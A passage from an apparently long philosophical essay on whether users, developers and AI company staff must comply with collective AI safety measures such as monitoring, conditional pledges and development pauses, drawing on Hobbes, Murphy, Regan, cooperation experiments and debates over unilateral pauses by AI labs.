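The day before, a member of parliament had asked whether the police could use the data. In his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021), Desmond Tan, a minister of state, confirmed that they could obtain it for criminal investigations. They didn't need a new power because the Criminal Procedure Code, as quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, lets the police demand any computer data they consider "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. TraceTogether changed its privacy statement the same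 day.

CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, a commentary from an American think tank, pointed out that this contradicted what lawmakers had said. The Online Citizen (2021) reported that Gerald Giam, an opposition politician, asked Tan whether police use would violate the privacy statement and worried that it might discourage people from joining. Tan replied that the government did not rule out using the data where citizens' safety was at stake. The police had used the data once, in a murder investigation, according to a news report reposted by the blog ifonlysingaporeans (2021).

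In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), published four days after Tan's answer, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office acknowledged its error in not telling people that the police code covered the data. It promised a law, which Parliament passed in February.

MDDI's official announcement, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), sets out the terms. Public agencies could use personal data from TraceTogether only for contact tracing or to investigate seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. This limit overrode any other law. An official who misused the data could be fined up to S$20,000, compared with the S$5,000 that Tan had cited in January, and could still be imprisoned for up to two years. Agencies had to delete the data as soon as practicable after the pandemic.

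The law protected people better than a minister's word, but less than the original promise. The seven categories included causing death, so the murder investigation would have been allowed. People who joined in 2020 had agreed to help trace infections, and issuing a new privacy statement didn't mean they had also agreed to help the police. The government had a good reason for wanting the exception, since few people would want detectives to ignore evidence that could identify a murderer, but it could have given that reason at the start and let people decide whether to join.

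The disclosure did not cause an obvious fall in sign-ups. By 1 February more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token. But this figure is weak evidence of trust, because people who expected to need TraceTogether to enter a shopping centre had reason to get it whatever they thought of the police. It also includes people who collected a token but never used it. Giam's worry about adoption may therefore have been right about use, even though sign-ups rose. MDDI credits the programme and other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half.

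A system's design can protect people better than a promise can. The NHS COVID-19 app matched contacts on people's own phones, so there was no central list of who had met whom for the police to request. An AI company that needs to find patterns across many accounts can't copy this design completely, but it can delete records quickly and let customers hold the encryption keys. It can also tell users before they join that a court or the police might obtain whatever it keeps. A law limiting later uses of those records should be in place by then, since people who learn about the risk afterwards can't take back what they have typed.

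### Putting the duty on the companies

Even with safeguards, people can still object that AI companies should deal with the danger they created. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that companies and governments often push responsibility for AI harms onto individuals. The AI companion app Replika, for example, carries a warning that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. They think such warnings shift attention from a product's design to its users' behaviour. They also cite research on climate change suggesting that arguments about personal conduct crowd out arguments about policy. They would rather see companies compensate victims, withdraw harmful products and face stricter laws.

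Maitra and colleagues are right that a warning label doesn't fulfil a company's duty. But they don't claim that users have no responsibility, and they accept that courts rightly penalise lawyers who cite cases an AI made up. They also don't settle what a responsible company may ask of its customers. A theatre owner has to install and pay for fire exits, and the audience still has to leave when the alarm sounds. Likewise, a company that tests its models properly and takes misuse seriously will probably still need some records to detect misuse.

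Some duties can't be moved to a company. Once people download a model to their own computers, its maker can't see what they do with it. A person who removes its safeguards and publishes the result is the one creating the new risk.

### When a person may refuse

Someone who has agreed to a measure may sometimes withdraw. Suppose the companies in the invented case start telling the government which users ask about protest marches. A user who agreed to a search for attackers didn't agree to that, and the companies can't hold her to a bargain they have broken. She may also refuse if the dangerous users have all moved elsewhere, because the programme then invades her privacy without protecting anyone. If a programme reviews people more closely because of their religion, they have a reason to refuse even if it catches some criminals.

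Her refusal doesn't cancel her other duties. If she learns that someone is planning to attack a hospital, she should still report it. She should also refuse openly if she safely can, because a false identity or misleading records could make real attackers harder to find. If the companies stop the abuse, her original reason for joining may apply again.

She may be wrong about the programme. Lena, the developer whose peers think her model is dangerous, had good reason to distrust her own judgement because she couldn't take back a published model. A user who wrongly refuses monitoring does much less damage and can change her mind later. Simmons's advice to decide case by case is therefore fairly safe for ordinary users but risky for people who could release something dangerous.

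### What could bind a sceptic

A sceptic like Simmons can accept a duty to join a collective measure if she has freely agreed to it. For monitoring, this would mean that the companies told her plainly what they would record and who might obtain it, and that she could decline and still use a reasonably good model. If she then agreed, she would have to keep her word even when she would rather not, as long as the companies kept theirs. An engineer who takes a job knowing that it includes reporting safety failures is bound in the same way.

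A developer could also have a duty to join a safety measure without agreeing to it, if joining were the only way to fulfil a duty she already had. If she can't find out whether her model is dangerous without outside testers, for example, she must either let them test it or keep it private. Simmons himself allows people to stay out of an arrangement that others depend on only if it can succeed without them. One harmless user among ten million easily meets that condition, but the only one of six companies that hasn't joined a halt does not. That company is also doing the dangerous work that the halt is meant to stop.

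## Whether the duty holds when others do not comply

Suppose that only two of the six companies that could build a dangerous model are willing to stop. Each might say that it would stop if the other four did, but has no duty to stop without them. A user who expects few others to accept monitoring could say much the same. The companies and the user are claiming that the duty is conditional, meaning that it binds them only if enough others comply.

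Some duties clearly depend on whether other people comply, and others clearly hold regardless. Nobody has to drive on the right in a country where everyone else drives on the left, but a man who beats his children can't excuse himself by pointing out that his neighbours beat theirs. Duties to comply with collective AI safety measures fall between these cases, and where each one falls depends on what changes when other people refuse to comply.

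### Why other people's conduct matters

If too few people take part, complying may achieve nothing, like one person pushing a lorry that only ten can move. Those who comply may also suffer losses, as when a company halts its work and its customers leave for a rival that didn't. And even where complying would do some good at little risk, a person may think it unfair to carry a burden that others have refused.

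These complaints excuse different things. A person may skip a futile act, but she should still look for something more useful to do, such as persuading others to join. If she refuses because of what she would lose, she is excused only until someone protects her from the loss. If she complains of unfairness, her complaint is against the people who refused, so it may not excuse her from helping people who did not refuse.

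A developer who privately reports a flaw in a model does good whether or not other developers report the flaws they find. She can't say that reporting is futile, though she may fear that the company will close her account for testing its safeguards. By contrast, the first users to join an optional monitoring programme add almost nothing to the search for dangerous users, but people who stay out gain no advantage over them.

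Duties not to endanger people depend the least on whether others comply. A developer with a working method for stripping a model's safeguards can't justify publishing it by saying that other developers publish theirs, unless publishing his would add no danger because theirs are already available.

### Hobbes on going first

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic defence of waiting for others to comply. Hobbes imagines people living without a government, each afraid of attack. They all have reason to seek peace by giving up some of their liberty, but each has to do so only if the others are willing too. Anyone who did so alone would "expose himself to prey, which no man is bound to".

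Hobbes argues that rules such as keeping agreements always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so a person must want them to take effect and make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards that. They bind in action (*in foro externo*) only when she has enough security that others will follow them too.

Hobbes excuses people from complying only while they lack security that others will comply too. Someone who has that security and still refuses, he says, "seeketh not peace, but war". He also holds that if one party to an agreement has already performed, the other must perform in turn. He imagines a fool who asks why he shouldn't break an agreement whenever breaking it benefits him. Hobbes answers that the fool needs allies to survive, and can't count on them to keep a partner who thinks it reasonable to cheat them.

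A person also can't escape an agreement by citing a fear he already had when he made it; the fear must come from something new. A company that joined a halt knowing that a rival was secretive can't later give that secrecy as its reason for leaving, but it could leave if it discovered that the rival was training a new model in a hidden data centre.

Hobbes's argument excuses people from complying alone if doing so would let others ruin them. It gives little excuse to a user who accepts monitoring while her neighbours refuse, because their refusal doesn't put her in their power. A company that halts alone has a stronger excuse, but only if its losses would be severe. Losing 2% of sales while waiting for a safety test isn't comparable to disarming among enemies. Even a company with a good excuse must make the "unfeigned" endeavour Hobbes requires, which presumably includes asking its rivals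 to stop.

### Doing more because others do less

Other people's refusal can also leave more work for those who comply. Suppose Priya and Tom agree to check twenty reports of possible ways around a model's safeguards, ten each, and Tom goes on holiday without checking any. Does Priya have to check his ten as well?

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy defends a "compliance condition" on the duty to help others. However few other people comply, the duty should never demand more of a person than it would if everyone did. *Give Till It Hurts?*, an essay on how much people must give, quotes him as saying, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

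Murphy's condition limits what Priya owes, but she still owes her own ten reports. The condition therefore doesn't support people who do nothing because others do nothing.

Critics reply with examples of emergencies. Horton (2011) discusses one in *Fairness and Fair Shares*. Jane and John come upon two drowning children, and each could easily save one, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane then has no duty to save the second child. Cullity objects that Jane has the same reason to save that child as she would if he were alone in the water, since he desperately needs help and she can easily give it. In Arneson's example, a hundred people are drowning, and Mel stands with ninety-nine others beside a hundred life preservers. If the others do nothing, Murphy's condition seems to allow Mel to throw one life preserver and walk away.

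Horton thinks that Murphy is right to object to the extra burden but wrong to make the limit absolute. Murphy doubts that the extra demand is unfair in the ordinary sense, because it falls on everyone alike. Horton responds with the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month. The warden can't make this fair by cheating every other prisoner in the same way. But Horton also holds that unfairness varies in degree and that other reasons can outweigh it. Jane must save the second child because doing so takes so little effort. If she had to spend years rescuing the children that John ignored, her objection might be strong enough to excuse her.

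In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) agrees that people must take up at least some of the slack, but blames the unfairness on those who leave it. If John doesn't save a child and Jane has to do his share, he wrongs both of them, and Jane can reasonably demand something from him afterwards.

Finley also considers a case in which two people shirk together. Six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers could save two easily or three with effort. One swimmer saves three while the other two, Smith and Jones, watch. Each man can say that he added nothing to her burden, because if he alone had helped, she would still have had to save three. Finley draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of voting to answer that both men contributed to her burden by doing nothing, though neither was decisive.

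On balance, Horton's view seems right. Priya should check Tom's ten reports if one of them might describe a way to attack a hospital, but she doesn't have to do his job for the rest of the year. This doesn't settle whether anyone may force her to do more than her share. Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* describes a view on which nobody may, though people still have a humanitarian obligation to do more.

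This dispute matters less for monitoring, because one user can't hand over another's records. Users who accept monitoring are more likely to wonder whether enough others will join to make it work.

### How sure a person needs to be

Amir and Beth each maintain half of a program that people use to run AI models on their own computers. They are considering a safety feature that works only if both add it. The table gives the results for Amir, in points that cover everything he cares about, including other people's safety. Beth's results are the same with the names reversed.

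| | Beth complies | Beth refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amir complies | 4 | 0 |
| Amir refuses | 3 | 3 |

If Amir refuses, he gets 3 points for certain. If he complies and the chance that Beth complies is p, he can expect 4p points. Complying is therefore better only if Beth is more than 75% likely to comply.

Amir and Beth each prefer that they both comply, but they may still both refuse. If Amir thinks there is only a 70% chance that Beth will comply, he will refuse. If Beth suspects that he thinks this, she will refuse too.

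People may be willing to do their share of a common project but hold back because they aren't confident that others will do theirs. Rawls called this the assurance problem in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought even people with a sense of justice might need a system of penalties so that each could rely on the others.

More participants make the problem harder. If a halt works only when all six companies stop, and the points are the same, a company needs to be more than 75% sure that the other five will all stop. If the companies decide independently, each of the other five must be more than 94% likely to stop.

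Complying is easier to justify when the loss from complying alone is smaller. If someone compensated Amir with 2 points whenever he complied and Beth didn't, he could expect 4p + 2(1 − p) points from complying, and would need to be only 50% sure that she would comply too. Governments or foundations could offer similar compensation to companies that delay a risky release. A company that accepted it would have less excuse for waiting for others to comply first.

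### When assurance is not enough

Amir gains nothing by refusing when Beth complies. He would gain in a prisoner's dilemma, for example if the safety feature made a program slower, so that whoever left it out won users from the other.

| | Beth complies | Beth refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amir complies | 4 | 0 |
| Amir refuses | 5 | 3 |

Now Amir gets more by refusing, whatever Beth does. If she complies, he gets 5 instead of 4, and if she doesn't, he gets 3 instead of 0. Even if he is certain that she will comply, he has no self-interested reason to comply himself. Yet if they both refuse, each gets 3, when both could have had 4. Rawls called this the isolation problem, because people who decide sensibly but separately all end up worse off than they could have been.

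Assurance that Beth will comply still changes what Amir owes. He can no longer say that his own compliance would be futile or would ruin him. He can say only that he would do better by refusing, which is no excuse under the principle of fair play, because she is already doing her part. Assurance can therefore create a duty that a selfish person might still not perform.

It may also be enough to move someone who cares about cooperation. If Amir values complying together at an extra 2 points, mutual compliance is worth 6 to him, and he will comply if 6p is greater than 5p + 3(1 − p), which again requires him to be more than 75% sure that Beth will comply. A penalty of 2 points for refusing would lower the threshold for a selfish person to 50%, though whether the law may impose one is a separate question.

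Beth's promise to comply is better evidence in the first case than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first case, if she plans to refuse, she gets 3 points whatever Amir does, so she has no reason to mislead him. In the prisoner's dilemma, she gains 2 points by tricking him into complying. Two companies may see the same halt in these different ways. A company that thinks the technology could kill everybody doesn't want to be the only one building it, while a company that thinks the danger is small may want to be. Since neither can be sure how the other sees the halt, they need inspections as well as promises.

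### Two people who wait for each other

Suppose two maintainers, Amir and Beth, each have a duty to provide a safety feature only if the other does. If both refuse, neither has done anything wrong, but their users go without the feature.

Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, showed that the same thing can happen to people who try to do as much good as they can. Whiff and Poof can each push a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the most good he could given what the other did, but the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

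Telling Whiff and Poof each to do her part in the best joint plan doesn't solve the problem. If Poof won't push, the result is worth 6 if Whiff doesn't push either, and nothing if she does. Regan wanted a theory that was "adaptable". *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, an online post about his book, explains that a theory is adaptable if any number of people who follow it are guaranteed to produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proved that none of the traditional theories has this property.

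His solution is to make cooperation part of the duty. Each person should first be ready to cooperate and find out who else is. Those who are ready should work out the best thing they can do together, treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and each should do her part. If Whiff and Poof are both ready, they both push. If Poof isn't, Whiff doesn't push and saves the 6. Neither can use the other's behaviour as an excuse for not being ready, because each had a duty to be ready whatever the other did.

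Jordan Howard Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that Regan addresses only what people ought to do given the facts, whatever they believe. In practice, Whiff may not know whether Poof is ready. If she can't find out, she could compare the average results of pushing and not pushing, which are equal when Poof has a 37.5% chance of pushing (10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625). Above that, pushing is better. But this brings back the original difficulty, because if each thinks the other's chance of pushing is below 37.5%, both will decide not to push.

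It helps to make the duty depend on whether others are willing to comply rather than on whether they already have. Two people who are each willing to comply if the other is, and who know this about each other, can act at once. So people who are willing on this condition ought to tell each other.

### Showing willingness

A person usually risks little by saying publicly that she is willing to comply, asking others where they stand, or taking a small first step that they can check. She can therefore have a duty to do these things even while the main duty doesn't bind her. A company that says it would halt if its rivals did, but never asks them whether they would or proposes a way to verify a halt, has not made the "unfeigned" endeavour that Hobbes requires. Its staff are in a more difficult position because they could lose their jobs by stopping.

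Sometimes talk isn't enough and somebody has to act first. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), a paper on how people come to rely on AI, borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. At a party where nobody is dancing, one guest is happy to dance alone, another will join when one person is dancing, and others wait for a small crowd.

Suppose that each of a hundred guests at a party will dance once a certain number of others are dancing: none for the first guest, one for the second, two for the third, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up dancing. But if the second guest needs to see two dancers instead of one, only the first guest dances. The guests' preferences are almost the same in both cases, so a low turnout doesn't prove that few people were willing to join.

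The duty to go first should therefore fall on those who would lose least by acting alone. A professor with a permanent post can publicly support a halt more safely than a junior researcher looking for a job. A company with large reserves can better afford to adopt a safety rule early than a start-up that needs investors next month. They do not have to accept ruin, but they can often spare others the risk of going first.

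### Pledges that take effect together

A conditional pledge lets everyone commit at the same time, so no one has to comply first. Suppose Amir and Beth can sign a court-enforced contract that requires each of them to comply only if both sign. Amir gets 4 points if both sign and 3 otherwise, since neither would have to comply. Signing can't hurt him and may help, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

Opponents of advanced AI have organised a conditional public pledge to march in Washington, DC, for an international treaty banning AI substantially smarter than any human. The pledge appears on the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organisers aim to give at least a month's notice of the date. They reason that a large march can be powerful,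 but a small one can send the wrong message. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, tells supporters that "you can be sure your presence will count".

By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 had asked for news. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, written when there were 711 pledges, the page's designer hoped to pass 1,000 because people might then begin to think the march could happen, and sign up too.

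People who commented on that post disagreed about the target. One thought the organisers should start with 10,000, since a successful march would bring more people to the next. Another would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. The designer thought a march of either size would take a similar amount of work, and didn't want to ask famous supporters for the same favour twice.

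The condition depends on how many people pledge, not on how many march. One commenter said that even with a month's notice, they would be free on fewer than half of days. If that were true of everyone, the organisers would need more than 200,000 pledges to bring 100,000 people to Washington. A signer can therefore be more confident that others have pledged than that they will march.

Anyone who wants the treaty and would join a march of 100,000 has little excuse for not signing the pledge, because signing takes a minute and commits her to nothing if the campaign fails. Once the target is reached, she has made a promise, and even a philosopher who bases all such duties on consent would expect her to keep it. Someone who rejects the treaty has no such reason to sign. According to the page, a ban on further development isn't useful if only one country adopts it. One commenter disagreed, believing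 the United States could substantially reduce the danger by slowing down for a few months at the right moment.

The number of signatures a pledge needs to take effect also matters for free-riding. If everyone must sign, nobody can stay out and still enjoy the result, but one holdout can block the pledge. With a lower threshold, the pledge can take effect despite a few refusals, but each person can hope that others will sign instead.

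### How people behave in experiments

Economists have tested how much people's cooperation depends on what others do. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens in total but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. The students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

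Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' average contribution rose to about half their tokens, and less as it rose further. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 later studies that used the same method, with about 7,100 participants. Roughly 60% were conditional cooperators and a little under 20% gave nothing.

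Each token given was worth 1.6 to the group even if nobody else gave one, so the students who held back weren't avoiding a futile act. They were probably trying to avoid being exploited, or doing what they thought was fair. Many also gave slightly less than the others' average. If everyone gave 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall from 10 tokens to about 3.5 after ten rounds, even though nobody had set out to free-ride.

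Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a case where contributions could be wasted. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund, which had to reach €120. If it fell short, everyone in the group risked losing whatever they had kept. Ten groups faced a 90% risk, ten faced 50% and ten faced 10%.

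Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 into a successful fund kept the other €20. If everyone paid nothing, each could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk and €36 at 10%, so groups facing a 10% risk had little financial reason to pay. The failures at 90% are more troubling because those groups came close to the target, collecting about €113 on average, and then usually lost the money they had kept as well.

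Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about a shared target affects cooperation. Ten players could each contribute up to 20 chips, and everyone lost €15 if the total fell below the target. When players knew the target was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, groups nearly always fell short. In a second study in 2014, groups often succeeded if the range was narrow.

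The difference comes from the effect of one more chip. When the group is one chip short of a known target, adding that chip saves each player €15. When the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip reduces the chance of a loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it and €1.50 to the group. Half of the chips were worth €1 each to their owners, so the uncertainty turned an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

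Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it becomes too dangerous, so companies considering a halt are more like the players who didn't know the target. They could agree on a limit, such as an amount of computing power, and each could check whether the others obeyed it. But they wouldn't know whether the limit was set at the right level, and a company that thought it too strict would be tempted to exceed it slightly.

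These results can't settle what people owe each other. If most people contribute only when others do, that doesn't show that they are entitled to, just as a survey finding that most people exaggerate on their CVs wouldn't show that exaggeration is honest. The players were also risking small sums that the experimenters had given them.

The experiments can help a person judge how likely others are to comply, which matters if her duty depends on their compliance. If Amir knew only that Beth resembled the people in Thöni and Volk's review, he could hardly be 75% sure that she would cooperate, since only about 60% of those people were conditional cooperators, and even a conditional cooperator would need to expect him to cooperate. He would have good reason to talk to her before deciding. Other experiments, in which players could punish those who gave nothing, are more relevant to enforcement.

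### AI tools that commit their users

AI could provide some of the missing assurance. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who use AI agents to deal with strangers. Each person chooses either an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or cheat, or a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Both sides can see which kind the other has chosen.

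In their illustration, two people who cooperate get 3 each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs, while for conditional cooperators, mutual cooperation is worth an extra 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators can't tell whom to trust, so they will cooperate only if at least half the population is like them. With moral AI, some cooperation occurs as long as conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

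But selfish people benefit most. Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu's formula implies that 60% of these cooperators adopt the moral AI. These adopters earn 1 on average, the same as they would if everyone cheated, though they also value the cooperation itself. Selfish people earn 1.8, because they can safely cheat anyone with a moral AI. If people who earn more become more common over time, as the model assumes, conditional cooperators decline towards a sixth of the population and the moral AI falls out of use.

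The result changes if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI they use. Everyone may then adopt the moral AI and refuse to trade with anyone who hasn't, so even selfish people have to adopt it to trade, and everyone earns 3. This isn't guaranteed, because the model also allows outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage. Ao and Wu have no data on real users, and it may be hard to verify what a stranger's AI can do.

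In the basic model, a person who adopts the moral AI commits herself even towards people who have not done the same, which Hobbes said nobody has to do. She has no duty to make that commitment if others will exploit it. If she has a right to refuse, she commits herself only towards people who have also committed, as the signers of a conditional pledge do. If reliable tools of this kind existed, people who say they would cooperate if they could trust the other side would have little reason not to use them.

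## Whether AI company staff must stop when rivals continue

Many people who build advanced AI models say publicly that the work may be dangerous and that everyone should slow down together, but they carry on because their rivals do. Suppose Nadia trains models at a company that takes safety seriously. She would gladly stop if engineers everywhere stopped. Stopping alone may only help a more careless company build the most advanced models first, but if she stays, she helps build something she thinks could kill a great many people.

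### What the companies have promised

Nadia's choice would be easier if her employer had promised to stop in time. Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and the news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already made its rules conditional in 2025. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

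In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The statement says that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, but it doesn't ask anyone who signed to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge gives people who would cooperate some of the assurance they need. But unlike the pledge to march on Washington, the statement doesn't commit its signatories to do anything, however many others sign.

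In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Without waiting for others, Anthropic committed to the first step, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. The other two, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries, need joint action. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei thinks only legislation can make every company comply.

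Amodei still rejects a general pause. In a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Nadia would find it hard to hold a company to it, since she can't see what its leaders believe.

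A company that waits for joint action must still make the sincere effort towards it that Hobbes required, and its staff have reason to check whether it does. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt a training run. The government would have to prove to a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and any order to halt would expire after 45 days. There may be honest reasons for limiting such a power, but an employee who stays because Anthropic is working for an enforceable slowdown has to consider that draft as well as the essays.

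### Why stopping alone might backfire

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander started the main dispute about this on 31 October. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts the available plans into two kinds. Plan A is a global pause, preferably for decades. Plan C applies if the world can't agree on one. The companies that care most about alignment (making AI act as people intend) would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted. They would use the time to study alignment with help from AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release their own system just before a rival could overtake them.

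Alexander prefers Plan A and argues against a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters think this is the only ethical course and have no plan for what happens if the race continues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's account of SURA's three parts. Under this position, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect others to race on. Safety-minded employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. Safety-minded countries should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

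Stopping alone might do harm. Suppose Nadia's company is six months ahead of a careless rival. If it keeps going until the danger is acute, which is when Alexander thinks research would be most useful, it can then spend six months making its system safe. If it stops today and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up in six months and the company loses that time. Resignations could do similar damage on a smaller scale, because Plan C needs good alignment teams and a company that will really stop once the danger is acute.

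How much damage this does depends on whether Plan C would work. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander puts the overall risk of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of the plan a 90% chance or better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, a company that protects a six-month lead does little to reduce the risk.

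Zvi agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, but he disagrees about what this implies for individuals. A movement may need to pursue both plans without each member having to do so. Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded employee left tomorrow, but a few more resignations might help it. The careful companies would lose a little skill, but the resignations might frighten the public and the remaining managers into more caution.

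### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of arguing against the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to adapt the definition later with other companies and countries. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

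The last condition greatly affects whether stopping is worth the risk. The table uses invented figures for the chance that things turn out well for humanity. Its last column shows how likely the others must be to follow for stopping to be the better choice.

| | Company continues | It stops, nobody follows | It stops, everyone follows | Chance of being followed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about alignment, permanent stop | 75% | 65% | 95% | 33% |
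| Optimist about alignment, pause that can end | 75% | 74% | 95% | 5% |
| Pessimist about alignment, permanent stop | 10% | 8% | 60% | 4% |

In the first row, the company risks losing 10 points to gain 20, so it should stop only if the others are more than one-third likely to follow. In the second row, it risks losing only one point. A temporary pause may also be more likely to succeed, because a rival that ignores it gains only a few weeks, while one that ignores a permanent stop could win the whole market. For the pessimist, even a small chance that others will follow is enough to justify a permanent stop, because she thinks that carrying on will probably end in disaster anyway.

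Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to simply stop. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals were doing and would do next, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that simply stops can wait to see what its rivals do. Lifland proposes something similar for countries, an immediate pause to show China that the other side is serious. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

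Anthropic's delay partly resembles Irving's proposal. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than a hundred other employees are following them. But Anthropic will end the delay when it is satisfied with its own safeguards, whatever its rivals do. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Neither company invited the other to join its pause, so these cases are little evidence of whether rivals would accept such an invitation.

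### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Nadia might think that these calculations are for executives. If she resigns, the company will hire another engineer and train the same model.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons points out that an equally good scientist will take it if he refuses. Glover distinguishes this from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. To counter the second excuse, he imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. The villagers go hungry again, just as the thousand switches in Parfit's example together cause agony. So Nadia can't excuse herself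 by saying that she is only one of 500 researchers.

But the example doesn't help if a spare bandit would replace anyone who stays at home, because the villagers would then lose their lunch whatever one bandit decides. Glover, who judged acts mainly by their results, accepted that the excuse "someone else would do it anyway" sometimes works, but he warned that refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse.

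How well it works for Nadia depends on how easily the company could replace her. If the 500 researchers contribute equally, a year of her work is worth about 17 hours of the company's progress. If replacing her takes three months and the new engineer is 90% as good, her departure would then delay the company by about six hours in the first year. For famous researchers, the delay could be much longer. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a later post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes good AI researchers as "nearly irreplaceable".

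Nadia can't combine this excuse with the argument that a careful company would lose its lead if she left. If delaying something dangerous by six hours doesn't matter, neither does shortening a lead by six hours. An alignment researcher is in a different position, because the company might replace her with someone less careful or give her post to a capabilities team.

Two years before Glover's paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case very close to Nadia's. George, a chemist with a family to support, can have a job at a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He deeply opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others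 do if he refrains.

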